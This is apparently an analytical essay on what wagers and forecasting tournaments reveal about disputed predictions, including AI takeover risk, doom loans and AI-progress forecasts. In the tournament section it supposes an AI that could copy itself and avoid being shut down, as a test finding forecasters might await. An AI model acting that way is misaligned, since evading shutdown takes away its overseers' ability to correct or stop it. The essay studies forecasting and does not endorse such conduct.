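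This story appears in most environmental economics textbooks, and some commentators treat it as proof that scarcity is not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 possible 25-year bets. The decade Simon bet on was one of the 15 worst for the metals.

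The periods overlap, so these percentages are less decisive than they look. A bet from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with a bet from 1981 to 1991. The twentieth century has only ten separate decades, and an earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of them. The data also end just after a steep rise in commodity prices. *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again* summarises a similar exercise by Paul Kedrosky, in which Simon would have won nearly every bet that started between 1980 and 1993, and Ehrlich would have won the later ones.

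Still, Simon would have won about 38% of the time if he had picked his decade at random. Even if a theory had predicted his win with certainty, the win would favor that theory over random choice by a likelihood ratio of only 2.6.

It is also unclear what the prices measured. Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices reflect how scarce one resource is relative to others, so they could fall even while resources in general were running down. *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon in effect sold Ehrlich's metals in 1980 and profited because they were cheaper to buy back in 1990. On that view, both men were betting against the 1980 market price, which already reflected miners' and manufacturers' expectations about scarcity. The payment depended on how far prices moved, so neither man had to state a probability.

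Caplan, who admires the bet, argued on Econlib (2008) that Ehrlich felt free to predict mass starvation when nobody asked him to bet, but had to settle for milder predictions, such as rising inequality, when he proposed terms for a rematch. Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on those terms. If Caplan is right, betting made Ehrlich more careful about what he claimed, which is a benefit even though the metal prices did little to show whose theory was better.

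### A catastrophe with a disputed cause

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, predicted on the website Long Bets that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, beginning no later than the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017. Pinker argued that any extreme event that has never happened is unlikely, and that few people have both the desire and the skill to cause one. Rees replied that rare disasters make up most of the total risk, so many years without one are little reassurance.

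Covid-19 killed 1.8 million people in 2020, a high enough toll for the bet, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. The outcome therefore depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren't ready* (2021) nevertheless declared it "already clear" from the death toll that Rees had won.

When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait for clearer evidence. Rees (2021) reported in their joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, that the consensus had since weakened, and warned that the bet might never be settled. He also said he had fervently hoped to lose.

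In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a new rule, based on a question on Metaculus (2020). Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that Covid-19 was more likely than not to have come from a laboratory. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, who thought Rees deserved to win, went through the list and found that the American agency had taken no position, several others had expressed no view, and Public Health England no longer existed. He also thought the Chinese agency would never blame a Chinese laboratory. The question resolved "no" in January 2025, so Pinker won.

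Just before the deadline, Pinker told Ridley that he would probably win the bet but put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards the laboratory. Pinker and Rees therefore both leaned towards the explanation that would have made Rees right, but Pinker won under the rule. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that a credence should take account of all relevant evidence, whereas a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline. He called the original wording "too-vague-to-settle" and said that his victory did not answer the scientific question.

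A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed existing intelligence without new evidence. Rees would still have lost if the CIA had published its view a month earlier, because the CIA is not a public health agency. ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025) describes the final report of a World Health Organization group that had worked for more than three years. The group's chair said most of the scientific data supported an animal origin, but the group could not get the data it needed to assess a laboratory accident.

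Scott Alexander, who had defended the animal origin on his blog, made a much larger bet on the same dispute. He announced in *Open Thread 446* (2026) that he had won $250,000 because polls of superforecasters had not come to favour a laboratory leak after two more years of evidence. He admitted that at least half of his reasoning was not about viruses. He thought that decisive evidence rarely comes out four to six years after an event, and that people rarely change their minds without it. Because he won when superforecasters kept their existing opinions, his win adds nothing to the case for an animal origin beyond the support those opinions already gave it.

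Long Bets sends all winnings to charity, which further weakens the link between stake and belief. A bettor who would have given $400 to charity anyway loses only the choice of charity if the bet fails. Gwern suggests in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that careful donors could profit by betting against the site's worse predictions, such as a 2007 prediction that Turkey would join the European Union by 2018.

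### Paying the pessimist first

Someone who correctly bets on human extinction can never collect, so Caplan paid his opponent in advance. In January 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The terms favour Caplan in doubtful cases, because he wins if any humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI governs them, or if a person deliberately uses AI to end the world.

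This arrangement is a loan that the borrower repays only if the world survives. A loan of $100 that is repaid as $200 after 13 years earns 5.5% a year, and Caplan called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

To see what his acceptance reveals, let *d* be the lender's credence in doom, *s* the yearly return after inflation on a safe investment, and *n* the number of years. If the lender compares the bet with a certain return of *s*, he gains when

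(1 − d) × 200 > 100 × (1 + s)ⁿ

which means that

d < 1 − (1 + s)ⁿ / 2

At a safe return of 2%, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, so the lender expects to gain if he puts the chance of doom below about 35%. He should accept whether he puts it at 0.0001% or 30%. Caplan regards the danger as fanciful, but his bet would look the same if he were as worried as most of the people who sign open letters about it.

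Even the 35% limit applies only if Caplan would otherwise have spent the money soon. If he would have saved it until 2030, the end of the world would make his savings as worthless as Yudkowsky's debt. If the world survives, the bet gives him $200 and the savings account gives him $129, so he should accept even if he thinks doom is 90% likely. He made a similar point when he said he would have given the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases.

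Vasco Grilo made a larger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn in 2024. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of powerful AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or his chosen charity €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Grilo expected shares to return 5% a year, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet. To match that, he needed at least a 60% chance of repayment. Ignoring the risk that Colbourn might not pay, the bet was therefore worthwhile for Grilo if he put the probability of doom below about 40%.

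Grilo estimated the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. The bet would have been worth making even if the danger over the whole period were a million times greater. He was much more concerned about repayment, since he expected to realise only 90% of the bet's potential benefits.

Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had also bet with Colbourn, paying him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. All three loans were still outstanding in December 2026.

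| Lender and borrower | Loan and repayment | Lender's yearly return after inflation, if repaid | Lender gains if credence in doom is below (safe return 2%) | Same, at a safe return of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, Yudkowsky | $100, $200 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo, Colbourn | €10,000, €20,000 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan, Colbourn | $250, $500 | at least 19% | about 46% | about 40% |

Over 13 years, raising the safe return from 2% to 5% cuts the limit for Caplan's first bet from 35% to 6%, although nothing about AI has changed.

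Better-chosen odds would not solve this. Suppose a lender requires 2% a year and asks for just enough extra to cover the risk of doom by 2030. On a $100 loan, he would want back $129.49 if he gave doom a 0.1% chance, $130.67 at 1%, and $161.70 at 20%. The terms might show whether he believed 20% or 1%. But the difference between 0.1% and 1% is only $1.18, less than the $1.66 he would add if he required 2.1% a year instead of 2%.

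At a 2% return, a borrower needed a credence in doom of 36% to gain from the first bet. Such a borrower would have given survival a 64% chance, so if everyone is still alive in 2030, the likelihood ratio against his forecast will be at most about 1.6. People will probably still say that Yudkowsky was wrong, as they did of Ehrlich.

### What the pessimist can do with the money

A common objection to these loans is that the pessimist can't make good use of the money. If he sets aside enough to repay it, he has gained nothing, and if he spends it, he may be unable to pay when the world survives. Yudkowsky himself raised a similar objection to Colbourn's bet. Another commenter, who agreed with Yudkowsky, argued that Colbourn would do better to donate to PauseAI directly than to raise the same donation by locking up twice the sum and never getting it back.

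Defenders reply that the borrower doesn't need to set the money aside, because someone with a steady income can spend $100 now and repay $200 out of wages in 2030, as people do with car loans. The parties could also set repayment a year after the deadline to give him time to earn the money. If he thinks doom is likely enough, he expects to come out ahead.

This works for $100 but gets harder as the sum grows. Someone lending $100,000 will want security, which ties up the borrower's capital. Colbourn offered to bet as much as $250,000 and struggled to find a way to guarantee payment. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable, and the other options required a trusted third party or collateral worth far more than the debt.

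People who bet that the world will end may also get better terms from ordinary lenders. If inflation runs at 2%, Yudkowsky will owe about $259 in 2030. A 13-year loan of $100 at 6% interest would have cost him $213, and he would not have had to repay that either if the world had ended. Colbourn could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, and at that rate a €10,000 debt would have grown to roughly €14,200 by the end of 2027, whereas he owes Grilo €20,000 plus inflation.

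Colbourn has explained that he bet mainly to show how seriously he takes the danger, which he thinks a public wager does better than a loan. He also thought that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth more than twice as much as money in 2028. He gave himself about an even chance of never having to repay, but these motives might have led him to accept the same terms at a much lower credence. Daniel could learn from the bet that Colbourn is committed to his cause, which is some evidence that he is sincere, but not that his credence is 50% rather than 20%.

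People can make even very large bets for publicity. In March 2023 the investor Balaji Srinivasan bet $1 million that the price of a bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, and said he wanted to draw attention to the danger of inflation. He conceded in early May, before the 90 days were up. His belief would have seemed unusually firm under Kant's test, which measures a person's belief by the stake they will accept.

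Caplan now argues more broadly that anyone who took the pessimists' view seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy the last years, and he has never met a pessimist who claims to be doing so. That may be a fair challenge to someone who is 90% sure of doom within four years, though such a person might also care about the lenders or want to spend the time preventing the disaster. It is a weak challenge to Ruth. Even if her whole 20% applied to the next 13 years, the chance of never repaying would be worth about 1.7 percentage points of interest a year to her, which is a reason to choose a slightly longer mortgage that nobody would notice.

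### Betting on protective policies

In 2026 Simon Lermen, who agrees that direct bets on extinction fail, proposed that pessimists bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on new data centres before 2030 or a serious agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China. A pessimist who bets that a moratorium will pass wins money if it does, when she expects to live longer, and loses money if it doesn't, when she would have had less use for it. Her opponent can share her pessimism about AI and need only disagree with her about what Congress will do.

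Suppose Ruth gives a moratorium a 10% chance of passing, and thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and 50% if it fails. If money is worth something only to survivors, a dollar is worth 1.8 times as much to her when the moratorium passes, so she will pay up to $16.67 for a ticket that pays $100 if the moratorium passes. An opponent who also gives it a 10% chance will sell her the ticket for $13, so the two can trade even though they agree on the moratorium's chances.

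An observer still can't tell from the price how likely Ruth thinks doom is. Someone who put survival at 9% with a moratorium and 5% without one would also value the dollar 1.8 times as highly, and would pay the same $16.67. Ruth's overall probability of doom is 46%, while the other person's is about 95%. An observer who already knew that both of them gave the moratorium a 10% chance could learn from the price only the factor by which they thought it would raise the chance of survival.

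Some pessimists may not want to take the "yes" side. A reader of the proposal pointed out that money is most useful to someone working on AI safety when a policy only just passes or only just fails, and much less useful when the danger is over or nothing can be done. It is hard to know which situation applies to a particular moratorium. Another reader objected that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives whoever bets against it a $100 incentive to block it. That incentive hardly matters when the bet is small, but a financially significant bet could affect the policy.

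### A bet on economic growth

Pessimists and sceptics can also avoid the problem of collecting by betting on what AI does to the economy while people are still around. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho on whether the American economy would grow explosively by the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet breaks even if the chance of explosive growth is 20%.

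MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15% above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. The comparison is with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. For example, if output per person fell by 10% and then rose by 15% in a year, it would be only 3.5% above the old peak.

The parties also agreed on one official data series and on which estimate counts. If the first figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions don't reopen the bet. The population figure counts only human beings, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Each bettor has a named opponent, and all payments rise with inflation. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides. The parties settled most of this in public over two days, adding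 the rules on recessions and on counting humans as they went. This is good evidence for Tabarrok's view that betting makes people state their claims precisely.

The bettors rely on each other's reputations instead of locking up money, so their odds avoid the discount for delayed settlement that distorts long-dated market prices. The break-even credence of 20% is still only a rough guide to what they believe. If explosive growth made a dollar worth half as much to everyone, the break-even credence would be a third.

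Precision also has a cost, because the terms leave out much of what people mean by transformative AI:

- Growth of 14% a year would make Americans two and a half times as rich in seven years, and MacAskill's side would lose.
- Explosive growth in China, or in the United States in 2035, would not count.
- If AI killed everyone in 2031 without a year of fast growth first, the terms would make Moll and Ho the winners.
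- Nothing in the conditions requires AI to be the cause. If a disaster killed 14% of Americans within a year and output held steady, output per person would rise by 16%, and the fast-growth side could win.

The last two cases are unlikely, but they matter to Ruth. She could be certain that AI would take control of the world and still bet on Moll's side if she expected no boom beforehand. A result in 2034 would therefore be evidence about rapid growth and only indirectly about danger. Even on growth, a win for Moll would be weak evidence, because someone who gave fast growth a 20% chance had already given him an 80% chance of winning.

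An earlier bet took the opposite approach to wording. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays him $1,000. The terms cover both an economic explosion, which would take average growth of about 7% a year, and a catastrophe. They also count production that official figures might miss, such as factories that AI systems build in space for their own purposes.

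Terms this broad require judgement, and Caplan himself is the judge. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output crossed either threshold. Karnofsky may well be right to trust him, but their bet depends on Caplan's honesty, whereas the growth bet is settled by a statistical table.

### Deciding when AI has arrived

Forecasting questions about general AI face the same trade-off between precision and coverage, usually without a bettor on each side looking for loopholes. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* discusses a Metaculus question on whether AI will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they believed this forecast in the ordinary sense of the words, they would want the safe transition to general AI to be a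 global priority. But the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the 96% under that definition, which they call "so watered down" that it means little for policy.

Metaculus has another question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. In June 2026 the median answer was 23 June 2028, and by July it was 3 September 2027, more than nine months earlier. According to Blockchain News (2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found in February 2026 that AI systems had met all the criteria except one, which involves an Atari game. If so, the median date partly reflects when someone will have a suitable system play the game and publish the result. A forecaster could move her date by nine months because of news about who was running the test, without changing her mind about AI.

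The main question on general AI, which requires a Turing test and robotics, is much more demanding. Its median forecast in July 2026 was 8 November 2030. Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet these criteria would not deserve to be called general AI, but only a handful of people had traded, so the number is weak evidence. The market's creator distrusted a checklist but had only his own opinion to replace it with, so he will settle the market by whether he feels comfortable calling the system general AI.

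People can disagree about whether a checklist has been met even when the claim is narrow. In June 2022 Alexander bet that within three years AI would be able to draw complicated scenes correctly. To win, he needed a system to get every element right in at least three of five listed descriptions. He claimed victory that September with pictures from a Google system, but an independent evaluator rejected the claim. Two other systems fell short in January 2024. Alexander (2025) reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that ChatGPT met the terms in June 2025, the last month allowed. With a more lenient evaluator, the same forecast would have been judged correct almost three years earlier.

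Several sceptics have lost bets on AI's progress. In March 2025, the mathematician Daniel Litt began a thread to counter predictions he thought were exaggerated, which led to a wager on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a top mathematics journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Writing a publishable proof is a much greater achievement than passing an exam, so the result shows real progress, and it came quickly enough that Litt publicly revised his opinion. But it is evidence of how fast AI is improving at mathematics, and Ruth and Daniel might agree about that while still disagreeing about a takeover.

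Two other sceptics, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, had bet that AI would reach no more than one of a list of milestones by the end of 2025. Before the deadline, one of them commented on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very probably lose. He said he had underestimated how fast AI would progress and hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. If he had extended the existing trends, he would have seen that they were likely to lose unless progress slowed sharply. Those trends were public when he made the bet, so someone could have pointed out the mistake then.

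## What forecasting tournaments show about track records

Losing one bet on AI milestones is only weak evidence of a forecaster's lack of skill, since good forecasters lose some bets too. In a tournament each person answers dozens of questions, so the organisers can see who is reliably accurate. The organisers still can't settle a question about an AI takeover. But if accuracy on questions that settle soon carried over to questions that may never settle, Ruth's and Daniel's records on elections and energy prices could help us decide whose takeover forecast to trust.

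### The tournament of 2022

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its 172 questions ranged from the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction by 2100. Participants worked in teams, debated their forecasts and wrote down their reasons. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

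The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good written arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. "Extinction" includes any fall in the population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

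| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, so the groups disagree partly about how soon the danger will come. Both put extinction by 2030 so close to zero that humanity's survival until then won't show which group forecast better.

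The disagreement had less effect on priorities. When the institute asked how to allocate an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers to reducing existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share of each.

Superforecasters earned the title mainly on questions about politics and economics that settled within a year or so. Hadshar points out that there is little evidence about how well they forecast technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike any in the past, and forecasting an AI takeover involves all three.

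### Thirty-eight settled questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the participants' 3rd percentile.

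Individual participants did not beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

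The groups differed most on AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
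| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, which surprised the experts too, though less. It is therefore more accurate to count the results as one surprise, which favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. If the results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters, which helped their scores on AI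 and hurt them on hydrogen. Someone judging by the AI questions alone would have concluded that experts forecast better, the opposite of the conclusion they would have drawn from the climate questions.

The institute then tested whether participants who had been accurate on the 38 short-run questions gave different estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

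That rules out a strong relationship but could easily miss a moderate one. Suppose skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions and luck for the rest, which is plausible when so many questions were easy and the four AI results moved together. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low estimates of AI risk would then appear as 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation must reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study would miss this one about half the time.

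Even a significant correlation would have been hard to interpret. Someone who habitually expects nothing to happen would have scored well on these questions and would also have given extinction a low probability. Their score would have come from a habit that works in years when little happens, so it would not show that they understood AI.

Accuracy in this tournament gives no reason to prefer the 0.38% estimate because superforecasters made it, or to dismiss the worried participants as bad forecasters. It also does not show that the two estimates are equally well supported. The next batch of questions settles in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

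### Why neither side moved

The tournament also aimed to test whether people could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing their best arguments, neither side had materially moved the other. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence as probability theory requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will prove them wrong. In support of this, they found that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. Those participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

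The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive after 2030 would produce the same pattern. The misjudgement of other people's forecasts is stronger evidence, because having good reasons for a 20% estimate does not explain why someone would overestimate how many people share it.

The institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with 22 people. This was the project in which the worried group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found little sign that the two groups had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice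 of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the project.

The main task was to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that they distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. The worried participants said that years of progress without such a finding would reassure them. For the typical pair of a sceptic and a worried participant, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by 5%.

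The example pair from the institute's report shows why large effects are hard to find. The worried participant at 25% and the sceptic at 1% would end up 2.8 points apart after a "yes" and 29.3 points apart after a "no". Both give "yes" a 20% chance, so the expected gap is 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, or 24 points, the same as before. Each would learn something from the answer, but neither should expect it to bring them closer together. Two people can expect an answer to do that only if they disagree beforehand about how likely it is.

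The groups disagreed about some things before 2030, but mostly about what would happen later. Both thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. The median worried participant said AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic said by 2450. The sceptics put the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group at 40%.

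Their forecasts about the near future were therefore too similar for the results to favour either side by much. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that peers changing their minds would strongly influence participants in both groups. They think this is mostly sensible, because a trusted colleague who has changed her mind has probably learned something. But if a whole group changes its estimates in 2030 because its members are watching each other, an outsider should not count those estimates as 11 separate judgements.

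### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Researchers need old forecasts with exact wording to find out whether forecasting skill lasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that such forecasts are scarce because a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce a result and many past forecasts are too imprecise to score.

In 1988 and 1997, as a minor part of a larger project, Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 all of those forecasts could be checked. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared how experts and well-educated generalists forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which countries' borders would change.

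The experts on nuclear weapons did well. They gave higher probabilities than the generalists did to events such as India's and Pakistan's weapons tests in 1998 and North Korea's in 2006, while raising fewer false alarms. When an expert put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, the forecast was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. The experts' average Brier penalty was 0.034, against 0.057 for the generalists. They also beat a forecast that nothing would change and one based on the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. One forecaster noted in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away.

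Experts on borders and secession had no such advantage. Their average penalty was 0.097 and the generalists' was 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors also grew about two and a half times as fast on this subject as on the other. So the experts' advantage lasted 25 years in one field and did not appear over any time span in the other, although the same people ran the study with the same scale and instructions.

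Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study was rough. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10% and had to round anything below 5% down to zero, which is why 65% of the answers were zero. The organisers chose subjects that change slowly but not too rarely, to give forecasters a fair chance of showing skill. Nobody would expect forecasters to show skill on a question like who will be the American president in 25 years.

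They suggest that the weapons experts succeeded because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has fewer durable principles about why borders move. The weapons experts were also better at adding up risk over time. A 1% annual risk comes to 63% over a century if the years are independent, but most people raise their estimates too little as the period lengthens. The weapons experts' estimates came closest to the correct totals, so in this field the more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

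In 1997 Tetlock also asked for estimates of the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Of the study's questions, this is the most similar to a question about an AI takeover, because no one had used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945 and the outcome would be a disaster.

| Use of a nuclear weapon within | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
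| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war has occurred, so the experts have the better score for the first 25 years. That score cannot help anyone choose between the two groups' estimates for the full century, because those estimates are practically the same.

Tetlock and colleagues also calculated how the scores would have changed if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The experts' penalty would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. The ranking depends on a single event, because the forecasters who give a disaster the lowest probability score best until it happens. The absence of a war also doesn't show that the experts' low forecasts were right. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a war.

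The question of how far forecasting skill carries over now applies to AI systems too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI systems that match the best human forecasters on mostly short-term questions. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the remaining task is to learn how this success declines on other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Because AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, researchers should be able to measure their short-run accuracy far more precisely than anyone measured it in 2022, but they will still have to wait until 2050 to check forecasts for that year.

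### The record on AI progress

The settled questions from 2022 suggested that forecasters underestimate AI, and later evidence mostly supports this. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen.

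Todd includes his own mistakes. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave about 2054 as the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

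Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other tests. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had based their forecasts on the test's difficulty instead of extending its existing trend. Extending the trend would have helped, as it would have in the 2022 tournament.

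A single survey can't show whether people learn from mistakes in their forecasts. In a survey of AI researchers published in 2018, the median date for general AI was 2061, and in one from 2023 it was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open whether the researchers had responded to progress or were following an old habit of placing general AI 15 to 25 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks the same panel questions every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its members include computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public.

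In the eighth wave of its survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Nate Silver's scale for the answers puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, as we would hope of people who had underestimated AI more.

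Even so, one of the panel's forecasts for the end of the year had nearly come true before the survey closed. The institute asked the panel to predict METR's estimate of the longest software task, measured in hours of expert work, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system managed an hour and a half. Experts and superforecasters expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

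Superforecasters also no longer expect general AI later than the experts do. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Participants were asked whether most of the panel would agree that general AI existed, so a careful participant had to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. An earlier question also depended on the panel's opinion, and titotal complained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had reported the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording and said its main findings were unaffected.

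Forecasters who expected very fast progress have also been surprised. At the AI Futures Project, the group behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, the member who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this likely to happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed it down.

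### From progress to takeover

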